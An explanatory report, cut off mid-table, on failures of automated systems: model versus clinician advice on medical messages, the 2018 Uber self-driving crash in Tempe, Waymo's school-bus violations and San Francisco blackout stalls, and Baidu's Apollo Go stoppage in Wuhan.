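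*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared clinicians with five models on messages reworded to sound uncertain. On the Reddit posts, clinicians were right 83.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.8% for the best model. On whether cancer patients could manage at home, however, clinicians scored 73.9%, and four of the five models scored higher. These figures measure accuracy after rewording, not how often the uncertain tone changed a decision.

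Even if a doctor and a model changed their advice equally often, the consequences could differ. Doctors have different habits, so a patient's next doctor may listen better, but a popular model can repeat the same mistake with everyone who writes in a certain way.

Where a hospital uses a model to draft replies, a clinician may also review the advice before it reaches the patient, but people who use ChatGPT Health at home get the answer directly. Review also depends on what the clinician reads. GPT-4 turned cases into conversations and then summarized them. The medical students recommended home care over 30% more when they read these summaries than when they read the original cases. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms.

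A reviewer who sees only a model's summary could therefore repeat the model's mistake, much as the banks in Gujarat relied on a phone number that the fraudsters had changed. Showing the reviewer the patient's own message would make the check more independent. The students did not see any model's advice, so their results do not show how often a reviewer would catch a wrong recommendation.

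## The pedestrian a test car kept reclassifying: Tempe, 2018

One of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Nobody had tried to mislead the car's cameras, unlike in experiments where researchers put stickers on road signs.

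The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed those seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source for what follows.

### The last six seconds

The car located objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. For most labels, the software also assigned the object a goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.

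Herzberg was walking from the central reservation towards the right-hand side of the road. She had to cross two turning lanes and the left through lane before she reached the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
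| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The software planned to steer round her 1.5 seconds before the impact, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for that. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing 39 mph.

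### How a steady walk became a series of new objects

Uber's software needed at least two positions of the same object to estimate its speed and direction. But it discarded the object's tracking history each time it changed the label, so it was repeatedly left with a single position for Herzberg and often treated her as stationary.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A woman walks towards a car's path at a steady 1.5 metres per second. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and will reach her crossing point in four seconds. The software measures her distance from the middle of the car's path once a second and gives her a different label each time.

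| Time | Her distance from the car's path | Label | Forecast for 4 seconds, history kept | Forecast for 4 seconds, history discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | Vehicle | 6.0 m away (speed unknown) | 6.0 m away |
| 1 s | 4.5 m | Other | 0 m: collision | 4.5 m away |
| 2 s | 3.0 m | Bicycle | 0 m: collision | 3.0 m away |

With the history, the second measurement is enough to predict the collision. She has moved 1.5 metres in one second, so in the remaining three seconds she will cover the other 4.5 metres and be in front of the car. The car is still 60 metres away and can stop in about 29 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). Without the history, all three forecasts put her safely to one side, and the software detects the danger only when she is in the car's path. If the car is two metres wide, that happens 0.67 seconds before the impact, when the car is 13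 metres from her.

Discarding the history does not explain every wrong prediction in Tempe. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software could use a full second of positions. It still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across it. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal attached to the label than to her actual movement, so a stable but wrong label would not necessarily have saved her.

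A stable "pedestrian" label might have let the software predict that Herzberg would cross the road. The software did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet (about 115 metres) from her. But it could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators practised for jaywalkers on a closed course with motorized dummies that stepped into the road.

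### One second without braking

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking. This gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when the second began.

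If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 40.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Constant braking at 7 m/s² from that point would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2. Within this limit, braking without the delay would still have led to an impact at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the limit.

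### The brakes Volvo had fitted

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

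Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In many of those 17, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not need to stop.

These results may be too favourable, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

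In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had detected the emergency. The two systems differed mainly in how they responded to it.

### The person who was supposed to be watching

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. A camera in the car showed her looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

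Uber banned operators from using phones while driving, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras in the cars, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule in less than a year, which should have been a warning. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

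The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. As the software improves and fails less often, supervisors become less ready for a failure, which makes human supervision a weaker fallback.

### How much did the changing labels explain?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

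The NTSB mentions the changing labels in its findings, not in this statement, and describes them as a limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage. It reasoned that software under development will make mistakes, so safety depends on what happens when it makes them.

This is a sound way to judge a test programme, but it can understate the software's part in the crash. Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for jaywalkers. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to avoid her. Better software could therefore have prevented the crash without the operator's help, although the new version contained several changes, so the result does not show what keeping the history would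 have achieved by itself.

The labels and the predictions based on them explain why the car did not start braking while it still had plenty of room, but not why nothing else stopped it. An attentive operator could have stopped it, and Volvo's automatic braking system probably would have.

Naming the operator first is also in tension with the NTSB's own conclusion that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If that conclusion is right, Uber relied on a fallback it should have expected to fail. But watching a show is different from letting one's attention drift, and the operator knew the rule against phones.

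### What changed afterwards

Uber suspended the operator, then laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also solved the problems that had led it to switch off Volvo's emergency braking. It changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so the braking now stayed on. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020.

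The rules changed less. The NTSB can only make recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require developers to submit their then-voluntary safety assessments and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 any other company could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018 that drew on the crash. The guidance called for two people, or one with extra training, in cars tested above 25 mph, but companies did not have to apply for a permit.

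### Waymo's cars and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a driverless Waymo taxi going around such a bus. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

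In other cases, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus but set off while its lights were still flashing, because Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a waiting car could determine that it "may be impeding the school bus" and drive on to get out of the way.

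In Tempe, the software misidentified what was in front of the car. In this case, according to Waymo, the car could identify the bus correctly and still break the law because a rule about courtesy overrode a rule that protects children, a problem that better sensors would not have fixed.

The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 and replaced from 5 November (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*), which suggests that an update had introduced the fault. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the recall affected 3,067 cars and that Waymo had updated them all by 17 November, before the formal recall in December. Waymo owned the fleet and sent out the new software itself, so nobody had to return a car.

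The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in the school year that began in August. In one, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo reported no injuries or collisions and said that the sensors and software for avoiding people had kept working. These systems offer some protection, but a child can run out from behind a bus, where no sensor can detect them.

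### Did the update work?

Waymo's chief safety officer claimed in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. The only evidence in the statement, which appears in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), was a figure on injuries to pedestrians in general. By then, Austin officials had counted at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

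The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?* reports that Waymo refused. Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours, but the pause would have protected children whether or not the update worked. The fines, $300 each according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, gave Waymo little reason to agree.

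On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an investigation into whether the recall had fixed the fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of cars at 2,895. Most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo finished installing the update, so the update did not solve the problem. These cars may have passed buses for a different reason, however, and NHTSA intends to find the causes. The NTSB is investigating separately, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

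Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Later updates may have fixed the problem that the first one didn't. But few school buses run in the summer, and a car receives a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. A better measure would be how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus, and the share of those times they drive on too soon.

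## Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut

During a power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped when they should have kept moving. The company had updated its cars a month earlier to stop for school buses. A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, and the taxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five of them had crowded the junction outside his home, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

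### 1,593 stops by 829 cars

When the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked Waymo on 9 January 2026 how many cars had stalled, the company's representative declined to answer because of "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed some of the data three weeks later.

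In its filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

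SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it evidently counted stops as cars, since that figure cannot be right if only 829 were there. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that some cars had stopped more than once, but Waymo has not published how many different cars stopped. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that some of the cars its staff fetched had parked out of the way.

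The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted. Waymo's answer contains no durations, and its representatives declined to give any at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. This is a serious gap because a forty-minute stop can keep an ambulance from a patient, while a two-minute stop is a nuisance. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. That figure also leaves out how long the cars waited, so it may count a car that waited a quarter of an hour before crossing as a success.

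### A blocked ambulance and two fires

The city's transport agency gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline combines that account with Waymo's filing and with the mayor's text messages, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
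| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car so that more crews can get in |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for remote assistance rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown, where a Waymo car blocks one of the crews |
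| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the car in Chinatown |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that "all locations are clear" |

The first crew reached the Chinatown fire within four minutes, so the robotaxi delayed only the reinforcements. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. Even if the delay did no medical harm, the case arguably counts as an incident under the OECD's definition, because it disrupted an emergency service.

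The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The true number is probably higher, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Still, robotaxis caused only a small part of the day's trouble. Emergency calls rose by about 40%, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis.

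Dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In at least four incidents, first responders moved the cars themselves, although Waymo knew of only two. A firefighter who encounters a stalled robotaxi first tries hand signals, then talks to the company through the car's speaker, and takes control only if the company cannot move the car remotely. The head of the city's emergency department told the March hearing that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance".

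### How a request for help became a traffic jam

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then cross in turn. In some cases, the car first sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it had few cars on the road.

Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark junctions for the first few hours. This is slightly too favourable, since *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports a complaint to the city about a robotaxi stalled at a dark traffic light moments after the power failed. The main trouble began at about 5 pm, when cars started sending requests faster than staff could answer them. The sun had just set, which may have made junctions without street lighting harder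 to assess. Cars waited in the road, other traffic had to squeeze past, and the streets grew more congested.

The staff who answer these requests work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty at any time. Waymo then had more than 2,500 cars, or roughly 36 for each person on duty. The staff give advice, which the car's software can reject. Only a separate team in the United States can move a stopped car.

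Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes that remote staff only give the cars advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. On 20 December the cars depended on such people, because they were programmed to wait until one replied.

### How the queue grows

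An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form in such a system. Suppose 800 cars are driving in an area without power. Each sends one request for every 10 minutes of driving, and staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At first, all 800 cars are moving and send 80 requests a minute, so the number of waiting cars grows by 40 a minute.

A waiting car sends no new requests, so the rate falls as the queue grows. If W cars are waiting, then

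requests per minute = (800 − W) / 10

The queue stops growing when this rate equals the 40 answers a minute, which happens when W is 400. From then on, 400 cars are moving and 400 are waiting, so a passenger would spend half the journey standing still. At 40 answers a minute, each car waits 400 / 40 = 10 minutes.

About 250 cars are waiting after 10 minutes, and about 380 after half an hour. On an ordinary day, each of the same cars might send one request an hour, or 13 a minute in total. The staff would then be busy only a third of the time, so the company would have little reason to expect a shortage.

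| Change | Requests per minute if all cars move | Answers per minute | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Half as many staff again | 80 | 60 | 600 | 200 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Twice the staff | 80 | 80 | Nearly 800 | Few | Under a minute |
| Half the requests per car | 40 | 40 | Nearly 800 | Few | Under a minute |
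| Half the cars | 40 | 40 | Nearly 400 | Few | Under a minute |
| Twice the cars | 160 | 40 | 400 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |

Doubling the staff or halving the requests would almost clear the queue, though a few cars would still wait when several requests arrived at once. The extra staff would have little to do on most days. Halving the requests is cheaper than hiring, but it removes half of the checks that Waymo had considered prudent.

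Staff who give 40 answers a minute can keep only 400 cars moving, however many are on the street. Waymo could therefore withdraw half of this imaginary fleet and still have about as many cars moving, with 400 fewer waiting and getting in the way. If it instead doubled the fleet without hiring anyone, the number of waiting cars would triple.

The example exaggerates what happened in San Francisco. It produces 2,400 ten-minute stops every hour, while Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in 11 hours. But it leaves out robotaxis blocking each other, which makes real jams worse. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some were doing this. A car at the back of a line cannot act on an answer from staff until the car in front has moved, so staff should deal with the front car first. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

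### What part the mobile network played

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot contact anyone for help. Two days after the outage, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its blog post the next day and its January filing, Waymo blamed the number of requests and did not mention the network. At the March hearing, it again described an overload.

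An overload calls for more staff, fewer requests or fewer cars, none of which would restore a lost connection.

Overload is the better-supported explanation. If the whole network had failed, the cars would have received no answers, yet most stopped cars eventually drove on and others kept crossing dark junctions. The time of the surge does not settle the question, because backup batteries at mobile masts can run down after a few hours, so a network failure could also have begun in the evening.

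A poor connection probably also made the overload worse, but Waymo has not published the connection data needed to measure the effect. If a car's pictures load slowly, staff take longer to answer each request. In the example, a fall from 40 answers a minute to 30 would leave 500 cars waiting about 17 minutes each.

Smith suggested another possible cause, that the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo (2024) had explained that a car may stop despite advice if its software determines that stopping is safest. But Waymo's later accounts do not indicate that cars often rejected advice that evening.

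### A sensible rule for one car

A single car that waits 20 seconds for confirmation at a dark junction delays a few drivers behind it by the same amount, while a car that crosses at the wrong moment may hit someone. Waiting is therefore the better choice, as is the stop that engineers call a minimal risk condition.

This reasoning assumes that an answer will come soon and that other traffic can get past, and both assumptions can fail when hundreds of cars stop. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who lives in San Francisco, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers will go round one stalled Waymo, but that a few stacked together look dangerous. The harm from one more stopped car therefore depends on how many have already stopped, which is not a factor in a rule written for a single car.

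Human drivers also make mistakes at junctions where the traffic lights are out, but their mistakes vary from driver to driver. One hesitates too long, and another crosses out of turn. Waymo's cars run the same software and depend on the same staff, so a problem that stops one may stop many at the same time.

If each of 800 cars had an independent 1% chance of being stuck at any moment, about eight would be stuck at a time, and almost never more than 20. As with a shared face check, a common cause can stop hundreds of cars on one evening even if the average stays the same. Tests of single cars, or averages over ordinary days, are therefore poor predictors of how many cars could be stuck at once.

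Waymo told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if this figure is right, it covers only crashes, not delays such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. A city could reasonably accept some blocked streets in exchange for so many fewer injuries, but it doesn't have to if the company can prevent the blockages.

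Shared software also lets a company correct a fault in every car at once, though an inadequate repair reaches the whole fleet too. In May 2026, after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated their software, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Another Waymo then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

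### Should Waymo have stopped sooner?

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

Waymo at first stressed the unusual scale of the outage. At the March hearing, its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get passengers safely to their destinations. The utility's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Cooper conceded that Waymo "did not perform well" and took responsibility for its poor communication with the city.

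The published times support Koopman. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and in the queue example the jam is almost at its worst after 30 minutes. Suspending service does not clear the streets, because cars must still pass junctions where the traffic lights are out on the way to a depot. This probably explains why the city received most reports after 6 pm. To be useful, the decision to suspend service has to come before a long queue forms.

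Waymo's concern about stranding passengers in a dark city was reasonable, but the company could have refused new bookings earlier and still completed the trips already under way. It also had a warning about its hotline on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

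Koopman's categories of software and management overlap here, because managers had chosen a software rule that made cars wait for staff. Waymo has since changed both. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo manager told Wang (2026) that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without sending a request. An automatic alert warns the company when such requests suddenly increase. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency.

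Marking a region reduces the number of requests in the queue, and the alert lets Waymo withdraw cars sooner. Waymo did not tell the city when it would have enough staff for a similar surge. If something other than dark traffic lights causes the next surge, the old limit may still apply.

The new setting also has to reach the cars, so it may not help if the mobile network fails first. It also removes a staff check that Waymo once wanted in this situation. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars don't need this check, but a better measure would be how often staff advised a car not to go.

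San Francisco wants state regulators to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, test them in exercises with the city and update them as their fleets grow. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules should address. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that require backup remote staff.

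The city's proposal is reasonable, because people waiting for an ambulance cannot choose how many staff Waymo employs. Exercises would also give regulators some evidence before an emergency, when they cannot easily check a promise of better software.

### Fireworks and floods

The best-documented disruptions since then tested Waymo's emergency management but not its new setting for blackouts. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, which lists no injuries. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that the cars blocked traffic for hours. Waymo would have had to keep cars away from the crowd or bring them back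 earlier, because faster answers from remote staff cannot move a car with an empty battery.

On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and Waymo cars again stopped in the road. The company paused its service at about 11 am. Five days later, it announced another pause before a storm forecast for Thanksgiving had arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This is close to what Koopman had recommended, and it suggests that Waymo now suspends service more readily. However, these pauses leave passengers without Waymo rides in bad weather, when many of them most want one.

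Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarizes an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. In the same article, Cummings estimates that a typical delay involving a Waymo car takes about 20 minutes to resolve. A company can withdraw its cars before a forecast storm, but an earthquake comes without warning and could knock out the traffic lights and the mobile network together.

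## Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis stopped on the streets and elevated roads of Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Neither the police nor the press reported any outside event that could explain the stoppage, such as the power cut that set off the trouble with Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

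*Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) summarizes the statement the traffic police issued early the next morning. The first calls about stopped cars came at around 8:57 pm. A preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure. All the passengers got out safely, and nobody was hurt. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

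It is unclear what share of the fleet this was. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, reports more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan, while Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) reports about 400. So roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fleet stopped in traffic, though many of the other cars may have been parked at the time.

### Two hours on an elevated road

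One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a trip that should have taken him 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

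HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？ 多人被困求救無門* describes a Mr Lu, evidently the same man. Lorries were speeding past the car on both sides, and his calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting off. Shortly after 10 pm the car drove itself to the roadside. He still did not dare to get out, because he did not know where he could walk, and he called the police. The police and a driver from Apollo Go reached him at about 11 pm.

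Another passenger, Ms Zhou, heard repeated warnings that her car had a problem and that she should not open the door. The car drove on for more than ten minutes before stopping on an elevated road. No Apollo Go employee came, and a passing traffic officer helped her leave. She still had to pay the fare.

A third passenger had less trouble. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), the car stopped just after a turn, and the screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button. An employee answered in less than 20 seconds, said a network fault was the cause and offered a refund. The door opened normally, and the passenger walked away.

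The traffic officer in the video also said that the doors worked. People stayed in their seats because of the traffic. Working doors are a good fallback in a side street, but they are of little use on an elevated road with lorries on both sides.

The emergency call was also unreliable. One passenger needed 30 minutes to reach a representative, according to the reporter Zeyi Yang, quoted by ForkLog. iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Probably more people were calling than the staff could handle. The staff may also not have known how widespread the problem was. In *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a customer service employee told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction and could only look into a problem if they had the car's number.

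Other drivers ran into some of the stopped taxis. Wang mentions online videos of rear-end collisions, and CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* reports at least three accidents, citing the trade publication Automotive World. The reports give no times, places or repair costs. The police statement mentions only that nobody was hurt and does not confirm the number of accidents, but the videos leave little doubt that there were collisions.

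### What is known about the cause

The police called their finding of a "system failure" preliminary, and the term rules out few causes. The network explanation came from Apollo Go's customer service and the recorded message in Lu's car. Unnamed people in the industry told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that the cars had probably met an unexpected condition, run a safety check and stopped on purpose. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) attributes this theory to the authorities, but the police statement does not include it.

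These explanations are compatible, since a network fault could be the system failure and the stop could be the cars' built-in response to it. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the fault was more likely in the link between the cars and Baidu's servers than in the driving software. By July, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presented the broken link as the established cause, without naming a source.

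A different explanation appeared in late April. NOWnews's *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！*, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports that a preliminary inquiry blamed Baidu's engineers. They had allegedly sent moving cars an unauthorized order to stop where they were and collect data. Carscoops attributes the claim to an unnamed source. If the claim is true, the cars carried out the order correctly, and the failure was that Baidu let someone send such an order to cars in traffic.

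Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the findings, and NOWnews expected the final report by the end of May. In late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily found in September that Baidu still had not explained the cause. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a long article on Apollo Go's business from 27 November, mentions the stoppage and months of corrective work but no official finding.

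### What could stop a hundred cars at once

A robotaxi steers and brakes with its own computers, but it relies on its operator's servers for maps, software, passenger assignments and remote assistance. A server may also have to confirm at short intervals that the car still has permission to drive, so that it cannot keep driving unsupervised if it loses contact.

Since nobody has published which of these services failed, if any did, the table is an analysis of the possibilities and not a finding.

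| What goes wrong | Effect on the cars | What the operator can still do remotely | Fit with the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mobile network fails | They lose all contact | Nothing, so staff must drive to each car | Poor, because at least one emergency call from a car got through quickly |
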